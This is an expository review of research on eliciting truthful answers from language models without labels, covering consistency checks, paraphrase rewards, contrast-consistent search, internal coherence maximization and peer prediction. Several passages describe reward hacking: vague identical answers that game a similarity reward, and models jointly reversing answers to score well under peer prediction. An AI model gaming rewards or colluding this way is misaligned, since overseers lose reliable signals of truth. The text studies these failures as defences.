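Consistency checks suit forecasts because researchers can run them before the outcomes are known. Fluri and colleagues put 1,220 variants of 380 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation check on 10.9% of pairs and the paraphrase check on 12.5% of questions, compared with 52.6% and 30.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a check based on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, GPT-4 was hardly better, with 58.8% strong violations against 68.6%. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since repeating the exact same question instead of paraphrasing it produced less than a fifth as many strong violations.

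They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on the Bayes check didn't improve. The prompt gave GPT-4 a procedure for passing the negation check, but there was no sign that its view of the world had become more consistent.

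Highly accurate systems can fail these checks too. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, evaluates positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions in ways that can't affect the outcome, and in 0.6% of cases the engine's evaluation changed by more than 0.25.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the betting argument into a measure that works for ten different checks. They treat the model's probabilities as opening prices in a market where each trade moves the price, and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, the profit is

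$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The profit is 0 when a and b sum to 1. For 0.6 and 0.6 it is 0.041, which is how much the summed logarithmic penalty falls when both move to 0.5. The researchers count a profit of at least 0.01 as a failure, which corresponds to stating 0.5 and 0.6. Stating 0.89 and 0.01 also gives a sum that is off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057 because the logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1.

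They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions whose outcomes were already known. The table shows the correlation between the models' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
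| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check is the most informative, possibly because it is harder to pass without knowledge. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The correlations for all ten checks combined are less impressive, because error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, correlated almost as well with the Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38). Much of the link between consistency and forecasting accuracy may therefore exist because better models are better at both. There may be no link for popular misconceptions, since Paleka and colleagues cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between paraphrase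 consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA.

A more direct test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and several related ones, adjusts the probabilities until they are consistent, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the check used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

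This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the total penalty over all the related questions. The penalty on the original question can still increase. If the claim is true, moving its probability from 0.6 to 0.5 raises that penalty from 0.16 to 0.25. The guaranteed reduction in the total is also so small that other errors can easily hide it.

### Newer models

Reasoning models still give inconsistent answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks that Paleka and colleagues ran on questions from forecasting sites. However, they used a stricter threshold than Fluri and colleagues did.

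GPT-5, from 2025, was much more stable on factual questions, but not fully reliable. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer it wrongly. Across three datasets, a single paraphrase led GPT-5 to a wrong answer on 6% to 10% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 15% to 26%. The corresponding ranges for Qwen2.5-3B were 38% to 48% and 82% to 87%.

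These results are for deliberately difficult wordings, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. Some failures may also occur because the paraphrase changed the meaning. A language model judged 87% of the paraphrases in one dataset equivalent to the originals, while human reviewers accepted 83% of a sample.

### Rewarding similar answers to different wordings

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) turns the paraphrase check into a training reward. The experiments use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and a language model answers from them. Training works as follows:

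1. Another language model writes six paraphrases of a question.
2. The search system retrieves five documents for each paraphrase.
3. The model in training writes four answers to each paraphrase, 24 in all.
4. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to answers to the other paraphrases. To save computing time, the researchers compare it with only three of the 20 available.
5. An ordinary GRPO update follows.

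The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases. Retrieving documents separately for each paraphrase may make agreement more informative than agreement among repeated samples. On average, two paraphrases shared only 27% to 52% of their retrieved documents, depending on the dataset. The researchers suggest that a correct answer is more likely than an invented one to recur across different wordings and documents; however, a false belief that the model holds regardless of the documents would also recur.

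The table compares models before and after this training. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that a language model judged consistent. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, which need long answers, accuracy is the share of answers that a language model judged correct. For TriviaQA, it is the share that exactly matched the reference.

| Model and dataset | Reward | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
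| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | Similarity only | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74.0% → 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | Similarity only | 53.2% → 59.3% | 61.0% → 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ELI5 | Similarity only | 35.3% → 42.8% | 38.0% → 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | Similarity only | 73.0% → 79.0% | 42.0% → 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | Similarity and correctness | 73.0% → 81.8% | 42.0% → 60.0% |

Agreement rose every time, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. The Llama model's accuracy rose four points on one dataset and fell two on the other. Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially on ELI5, though its final accuracy ranged from 46% to 58% depending on the similarity measure in the reward.

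Training on similarity alone probably raised the TriviaQA score more by teaching the model to write the bare answer than by helping it find the right one. Under a looser measure, which accepts any output that contains the right answer, accuracy rose only from 58% to 59%, compared with 68% when the reward included correctness.

Like the majority-vote reward, this one is easy to hack, because a model can give the same vague reply to every wording of a question. The researchers therefore added a small KL penalty for long answers. They recommend choosing the size of the penalty by measuring accuracy on a small held-out set, and warn against using the training reward, which keeps rising as the penalty weakens. They treat it as a warning sign of collapse when answers share more words while judged agreement or accuracy falls.

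### When a paraphrase changes the question

Paraphrases can introduce errors. For datasets with short answers, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* gave the paraphrasing model the correct answer and instructed it to keep that answer unchanged. On HotpotQA, an untrained Llama model gave an exact-match answer to 37.0% of the original questions and 36.4% of these paraphrases. The figure fell to 27.4% when the paraphrasing model was not given the correct answer.

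One paraphrase turned a question about someone's nationality, with the answer "American", into one about their ethnic background. A similarity reward would train the model to give both questions the same answer, even though their correct answers differ. The paraphraser also had access to the reference answers when it rewrote TriviaQA questions, so the similarity-only training on that dataset wasn't fully label-free. The long-answer datasets avoid this problem because the paraphraser didn't have their reference answers.

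Developers can instead ask another model to filter out paraphrases that change the meaning, as Yu and colleagues did. But their own training experiment still used correct answers. They paired the accepted paraphrases with the answers from the SimpleQuestions dataset and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, so theirs is ordinary supervised training with more varied questions. They then tested it on new questions with eight paraphrases each:

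| Measure, using Yu and colleagues' paraphrases | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over paraphrases | 21.2% → 26.4% | 14.3% → 17.0% |
| Questions answered correctly in every accepted wording | 6.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| Questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 38.3% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

The model became much more consistent and somewhat more accurate, but it could answer fewer questions correctly in at least one wording. The same pattern appeared with paraphrases from three other models. Training mostly extended correct answers to more wordings of the same question, and for some questions it removed the only correct answers. If this happens even when every training answer is correct, a reward for agreement alone seems unlikely to add knowledge.

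### Misleading context

A model can also answer a question consistently until it sees misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named the right Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union until it saw other agents agree on a different mathematician. Perfect agreement among samples is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer in a different context.

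The added context stated a wrong answer in some tests and, in others, contained only true statements about something else, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer was Newton. Some doubt may be reasonable when several apparently independent peers disagree with a model. Changing the answer is harder to justify after true statements about something else, because they give no reason to doubt it.

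Xu and colleagues propose to identify fragile answers by testing what the model knows about neighboring facts. If a model knows who held a post, it should also know something about that person's career. For a target question with m neighboring questions, about eight on average, their score is

$$S=p_0\,(p_1p_2\cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

where p<sub>0</sub> is the share of samples that answer the target question correctly and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>m</sub> are the shares for the neighbors. For example, if a model always answers the target question correctly but has success rates of 0.9 and 0.4 on two neighbors, the score is √0.36 = 0.6.

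The score helped predict which answers would withstand misleading messages. Among questions that the Qwen3 model had always answered correctly, one round of such messages from other agents reduced accuracy to 82.4% for the 35% with the highest scores and to 70.8% for the 35% with the lowest. However, every p in the formula is a rate of correct answers, so the score requires an answer key for the target question and all its neighbors. If developers replaced correctness with agreement, a model with a consistent set of false beliefs could get a perfect score.

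### Training a model to ignore cues

The cue check can serve as a training signal without a reference answer. To reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, developers can record the model's answer to a neutral question and train it to give the same answer after the user has stated an opinion. The neutral answers are the training targets, so at best the model will be as accurate when the user states an opinion as when the user doesn't.

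Xu and colleagues' structure-aware training applies the same principle to distracting context in general. A frozen copy of the model answers each question without added context. The model being trained answers the same question after related facts or unrelated text, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution over answers and the frozen copy's. Before this consistency training, the researchers used correct answers to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 100 facts it had got wrong.

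The consistency training hardly changed accuracy without added context (92.4% before and 93.0% after), but it raised accuracy from 20.1% to 58.1% under pressure from misleading peers and from 41.6% to 63.0% with misleading sources. It made correct answers more resistant to misleading context but taught the model almost no new ones. These tests used the opinions of other agents and outside sources, so they are only indirect evidence about how a user's opinions affect the model.

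The gain in accuracy under pressure depended on the frozen copy usually being right. If its neutral answer had wrongly said that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the same procedure would have made the model repeat this more reliably, even when given a medical article that refuted it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make a model more likely to repeat false information despite corrective evidence.

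Asking a related question can reveal that kind of mistake better than rewording the original one. For example, a model that names the Three Laws of Robotics whenever someone asks what rules all artificial intelligences follow may still answer "no" when asked whether they all follow the same rules. These answers conflict, but a reward for consistency alone is the same whether the model resolves the conflict by rejecting the first question's false premise or by claiming that every artificial intelligence obeys the Three Laws.

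## Labelling a set of questions by coherence alone

A contradiction between two answers rarely shows which one is wrong. A larger set of claims provides more evidence, since a false claim has to fit with all the others. Some researchers therefore label many claims at once. They look for the most coherent assignment of "true" and "false", meaning the one whose labels best obey logic and support one another. To measure coherence, they use a language model's own judgements of which claims fit together. If the most coherent labelling is also the true one, developers can train on it as they would on known correct answers.

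### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It ignores what the model writes and looks at its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
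2. Run the model on both statements and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the final word alone no longer separates the two groups.
4. Fit a probe, a simple formula that converts a statement's activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe's parameters minimise the average over all pairs of

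$$[p^+-(1-p^-)]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

where p<sup>+</sup> is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p<sup>−</sup> the probability for the "No" statement. The first term rewards consistency, because it is 0 only if the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the other term rewards confidence by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

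The loss is 0 when the probe gives a statement a probability of 1 and its negation 0, but also when it gives them 0 and 1. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true can therefore have the same loss as one that gets everything right. Burns and colleagues used labels to determine which of the two they had, but they also describe how to do this without labels, in principle, by using conjunctions.

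CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Prompting the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels averaged 83.7%. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This cut the accuracy of directly prompting one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the prefix may have disrupted the output merely by being unfamiliar. The result is therefore not clear evidence that CCS can recover the right answer when a model's output is false.

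A cruder method, principal component analysis (PCA), did almost as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction in which these differences varied most. Classifying statements by that direction alone gave 70.1% accuracy, although PCA has no consistency term. They concluded that truth is a salient feature inside language models, meaning that it is easy to find. If so, CCS may work more because truth is salient in these datasets than because of logical consistency.

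### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply coherence to the labels themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a labelling D the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\,|\,x_i,\text{ all other labelled claims})-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim x<sub>i</sub>, a pretrained model receives all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to the label y<sub>i</sub>. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from examples. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, usually 50 at the start, sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions.

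Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- A: lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: honesty is more harmless than lying.
- C: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

A and B can't both be true, and neither can C and D. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose the model assigns these probabilities to each label when shown the other three:

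| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label | Sum of logarithms | Contradictions | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| A and C | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| B and C | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 (two pairs, each counted in both orders) | −14 |

Labelling B and C true scores badly because no familiar idea of harmlessness fits both labels. Labelling A and C true follows the reverse of the correct rule, which is just as simple. It scores lower than the correct labelling because the model has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean. This gives ICM a way to choose between a labelling and its reverse, which CCS lacks.

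In this example the best score goes to the labelling that calls everything true, since a rule of "always true" is very predictable and the penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising U still left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already labelled. It may also be one that already has a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes.
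3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more likely in view of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts another one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search leave a poor labelling. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but only 8% when T is 2. The search took between two and four iterations per claim on average, and its accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

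For factual questions, the only logical rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. The rule allows all the answers to be false, as they are when the question has a false premise. For example, if the claims are rival lists of rules that all artificial intelligences follow, ICM can label every list false.

### Results against true labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: checking solutions to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), marking answers to TruthfulQA, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models given each kind of label. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better sign.

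| Task | True labels | Human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | see below | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

ICM scored within about a point of true labels on all three tasks that had them. The researchers at first thought this was too good to be true, so they repeated the work using files with the labels removed, and one of them replicated it with separate code.

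The gender task is the best evidence that coherence can outdo human supervision, because people are bad at it and the true answers are known. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and the human labels available for training were only 53.8% accurate. ICM used neither human labels nor true labels, but it matched the result from training on true labels. The model had presumably learned in pretraining how men and women tend to write, and ICM made it apply that pattern consistently. ICM would probably still mislabel an author who doesn't fit the pattern.

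Wen and colleagues also used ICM at a larger scale, to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, then used that model to train an assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure how highly that model rated the replies, which isn't the same as truthfulness.

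To show where ICM fails, the researchers built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The sun rule is coherent and easy to learn from examples, but nothing led the search to it. The search for coherent labels instead recovered the model's existing idea of a good poem, which was wrong for this dataset.

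### Coherence as regularization

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a prior, which in practice is a pretrained language model. It calculates this by adding up the log probability of each answer given the answers before it, whereas ICM conditions each label on all the others.

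Their example is about which sauces people use on burgers and on fries. Suppose 30% of people use mayonnaise on both, and the other 70% divide equally among four pairs: mustard or something else on burgers, with ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise is then the least common choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, so picking the most common answer to each question separately would never produce it. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others. In the same way, true answers that support one another could together be more probable than false answers that are each more popular.

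Taken with its sign reversed, coherence in base 2 is the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the prior. Preferring coherent answers is therefore a form of regularization, the practice of penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't merely memorise its data. If N randomly chosen questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers with description length b differs from its accuracy on those N questions by at most

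$$\sqrt{\frac{2b+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 23 percentage points if the description takes 50 bits, and at most 71 points if it takes 500 bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from the prior closest to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior.

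The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. It gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, with a very small δ, and the paper acknowledges that another regularizer could do better on typical problems. The definition of coherence also requires that the order of the answers make no difference, which is only roughly true of language models. Most importantly here, the bound needs the N known answers. The paper separately conjectures that coherence alone is enough when the prior has already absorbed its training data, and supports this with a heuristic argument.

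Their preliminary experiments show that coherence is promising but can go wrong. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to mathematics solutions that GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing than to honest ones. The honest solutions scored higher when the judge instead measured how much the solutions in each related group supported one another. In another test, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems based on its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires labels.

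In a further experiment, which the authors call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones in the same way. The scientific answers gradually grew closer in tone to the emotional ones, until the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation".

### The most salient distinction need not be truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) had already made a general objection of this kind to CCS. If a set of questions is divided into two groups in any way, for instance by whether each has an odd or even number of words, a probe that answers "yes" with certainty to one group and "no" to the other has a loss of exactly 0, because its probabilities for each pair are consistent and confident. The loss therefore can't single out truth. The proof shows only that such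 probes exist, not that training finds them, so the outcome depends on which distinction is easiest for a probe to pick up.

The researchers then tested what training does find. They used film reviews, which CCS normally classifies well as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, CCS and PCA fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and some of the probes did so perfectly.

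Real data rarely contain anything so obvious, so they next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and introduced her as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The effect was weaker in a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and became similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but never stated her answer, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view on the examples to which that attitude applied.

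Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to this objection, because an arbitrary division of the questions gives the model no rule to infer. That deals with arbitrary divisions, but a model can also infer rules from examples that follow Alice's opinion, a political leaning or a popular belief.

### Harder datasets

Canavan and colleagues tested the objection on a wider range of methods, including CCS, PCA and bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which is related to ICM but takes less compute. In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model labels the examples, then relabels them repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found these labels about as accurate as ICM's, but Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself.

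Accuracy fell more when the distraction was more conspicuous. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

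The researchers also used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, choosing labels so that accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave labels that roughly matched political leaning. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Results were similar for online comments, where most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

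Unbalanced training sets had less predictable effects. If every claim in the set is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so subtracting each group's average from its statements should remove the evidence of truth along with the effect of the wording. CCS and PCA became much worse when the GSM8K training set contained only correct solutions but, oddly, did as well as usual or better when it contained only incorrect ones.

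Imbalance matters most in tasks such as spotting malicious computer commands, where nearly all examples are harmless. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them achieved an AUROC above 0.75 at telling malicious sequences from safe ones.

For questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues used their mixture of arithmetic solutions and normative political claims, and measured how much of the variation in truth scores came from the arithmetic. Ideally this share is close to 100%, with little variation among the political claims, while 50% means that the two sets of scores look alike. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic, but none reached 60% on this measure. The interest-rate forecast could have the same problem, since a method that pushes every claim towards "true" or "false" is unlikely to assign a probability of 60%.

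### Ensembles and easier labelled tasks

One proposed remedy, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is to group similar pairs of activations and normalise each group separately, so that a feature such as Alice's opinion no longer stands out. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement from this when the distracting feature was a professor's opinion.

They had more hope for ensembles. Even if the most salient direction isn't truth, one of the next few hundred might be, so they combined 128 or 256 probes. In one version, they counted each probe's vote positively if it agreed with the ensemble so far and negatively if it disagreed.

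Another approach is easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train on an easier task with reliable labels and hope that what the model learns carries over. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. They also added this supervised loss to the CCS loss, and used the easy task to weight the probes in an ensemble.

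Easy labels were clearly useful for the malicious commands. The probe never used the unbalanced training set, so imbalance couldn't affect it, and its AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. With the 8B model its AUROC was only 0.67, worse than CCS on a balanced set. The probe also followed political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, where only the PCA ensembles did better. No combination was reliable across all the tests, and choosing the right one for a new task would require some labels from that task.

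### What is true and what people say is true

On TruthfulQA, coherence separated truth from popular belief. The pretrained Llama model was correct about 60% of the time when asked directly, and ICM raised this to 90.9%. Evidently, a model trained on both the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the articles debunking it can find a labelling that agrees with the articles.

However, TruthfulQA may make this look easier than it is. All its questions were written to elicit falsehoods, so a rule such as "reject whatever sounds like a myth" would produce many of the same labels as judging by truth. The benchmark also dates from 2021, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's pretraining data included it. The low accuracy without ICM suggests, though, that the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

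An ordinary set of claims is a harder test. Suppose 20 claims in a set of 1,000 are popular misconceptions. A labelling that follows the evidence and one that follows common belief agree on the other 980, so those labels don't favour either rule. The misconceptions then get whichever labels are more natural for the model. The Alpaca result shows that coherence can also recover popular opinion, because the reference there was the majority view of four people.

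Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's knowledge rules out most coherent falsehoods. They require the true answers to be more coherent under the prior than an average set of answers drawn from it, and accept that the method may otherwise settle on a falsehood. This condition plausibly holds for the misconception about knuckle cracking if the set also includes claims about joints and cartilage that conflict with it. It holds less plausibly for a belief with few connections to others, or for one that belongs to a group of errors that support each other. Their theorem doesn't help in such cases, because it defines accuracy as agreement with the distribution that generates the answers. If that distribution is what people write, repeating a common misconception counts as accurate.

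Farquhar and colleagues expect methods after CCS to have the same problem, since a model that can simulate other people's beliefs must represent those beliefs as well as its own knowledge. Labelled examples from easy tasks won't resolve the ambiguity if people generally get those tasks right. For example, people agree on which of two numbers is larger, so a probe trained on such comparisons could have learned either "true" or "what people say". To separate the two, the labelled examples would have to include questions that most people get wrong but whose answers someone has checked.

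## Scoring answers by how well they predict other models' answers

If a model repeats a false belief in every context, comparing its answers with each other won't reveal the error. A different model might not hold that belief, so developers could compare the two models' answers. But rewarding models just for agreeing has the same weaknesses as the majority-vote reward, which favours empty agreement and penalises unpopular truths. Peer prediction instead scores an answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers, which an answer can do without matching them.

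### Predicting a report without matching it

Economists devised the method to get honest reviews from people when nobody could verify a product's quality (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004, *Eliciting Informative Feedback*). In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If she is rewarded for matching the next buyer's review, she does better by claiming she liked the product.

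In Miller and colleagues' method, a central program turns one buyer's review into a forecast of another buyer's review. After a bad review the forecast is 54% good and 46% bad, and after a good review it is 71% good and 29% bad. The program then scores the forecast against the other buyer's actual review with a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score. Under that score, a buyer who had a bad experience has an expected penalty of 0.69 if she reports it honestly and 0.75 if she reports a good one. Honesty has the lower expected penalty because it makes the forecast match the probabilities she believes.

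The program needs information about how experiences depend on quality, and the method only works if the other buyers are honest too. Honesty here is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the program to know these probabilities, although respondents must still have the same prior beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents collectively predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

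Suppose 70% of respondents say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 30% know that this is a popular misconception and predict that 80% of people will repeat it. On average, respondents predict that 13% of people will give the correct answer. Since 30% actually give it, the answer is surprisingly common and scores well, although it would lose a majority vote.

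Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose answers rather than to reward people. According to MIT News, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across subjects including general knowledge and dermatologists' diagnoses. The comparison can only help if some people know the truth and know that most others don't.

### A third model measures the prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. The score involves three roles:

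- The source is the participant whose answer receives the score.
- The target is another participant, whose answer the expert has to predict.
- The expert is a separate model, which may be much weaker than the participants.

If A<sub>s</sub> is the source's answer, A<sub>t</sub> is the target's and P<sub>j</sub> is the probability that expert j assigns, the source earns

$$\log P_j(A_t\,|\,A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)$$

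A source's score against a target is the gain in the expert's log probability of the target's answer when the expert is given the source's answer. Each participant acts as the source with every other participant as the target, and its final score is an average over targets and experts.

To measure these probabilities, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. They record the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of the target's answer, then repeat the measurement with a prompt that leaves out the source. The answers are explanations, typically of 300 to 1,000 words, so the score depends mostly on how well one explanation predicts another, and little on the final answer.

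The expert can also receive a reward of log P<sub>j</sub>(A<sub>t</sub> | A<sub>s</sub>) + log P<sub>j</sub>(A<sub>t</sub>). This is the logarithmic score for its two predictions, so its best policy is to report its actual probability estimates. Qiu and colleagues assumed that weak experts would be honest, so they did not use this reward in their experiments.

### A yes-or-no example

Suppose two participants answer yes-or-no questions. Each honest answer is "yes" half the time, and two honest answers match 80% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives 0.8 to the same answer as the source's and 0.2 to the opposite one. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, an honest source earns on average

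$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.19$$

If the source alone starts reversing its answers, they match the target's only 20% of the time, and the average falls to 0.2 × 0.47 − 0.8 × 0.92 = −0.64. The table adds other combinations. The expert's predictions suit the target's behaviour in every row except the fourth, where the source has secretly stopped giving informative answers.

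| Source | Target | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.19 |
| Reverses every answer | Honest | −0.64 |
| Reverses every answer | Reverses every answer | 0.19 |
| Always says "yes" | Honest | −0.22 |
| Always says "yes" | Always says "yes" | 0 |
| Honest | Reverses every answer | −0.64 |

The fifth row shows the advantage of peer prediction over rewarding agreement. A model that ends every solution with "0" gets the maximum score under majority voting, but under peer prediction it scores 0 once the expert has learned to expect "0", because another "0" adds no information. Peer prediction therefore discourages the kind of collapse that ended many self-training runs.

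However, the score rewards models for sharing information, whatever code they use to express it. If they all reverse every answer, they score as well as if they were all honest. The expert's best predictions are the same either way in this symmetrical example, so it doesn't need to detect the reversal. Once all the models have adopted this convention, a single model that goes back to answering honestly scores −0.64.

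### When honesty is an equilibrium

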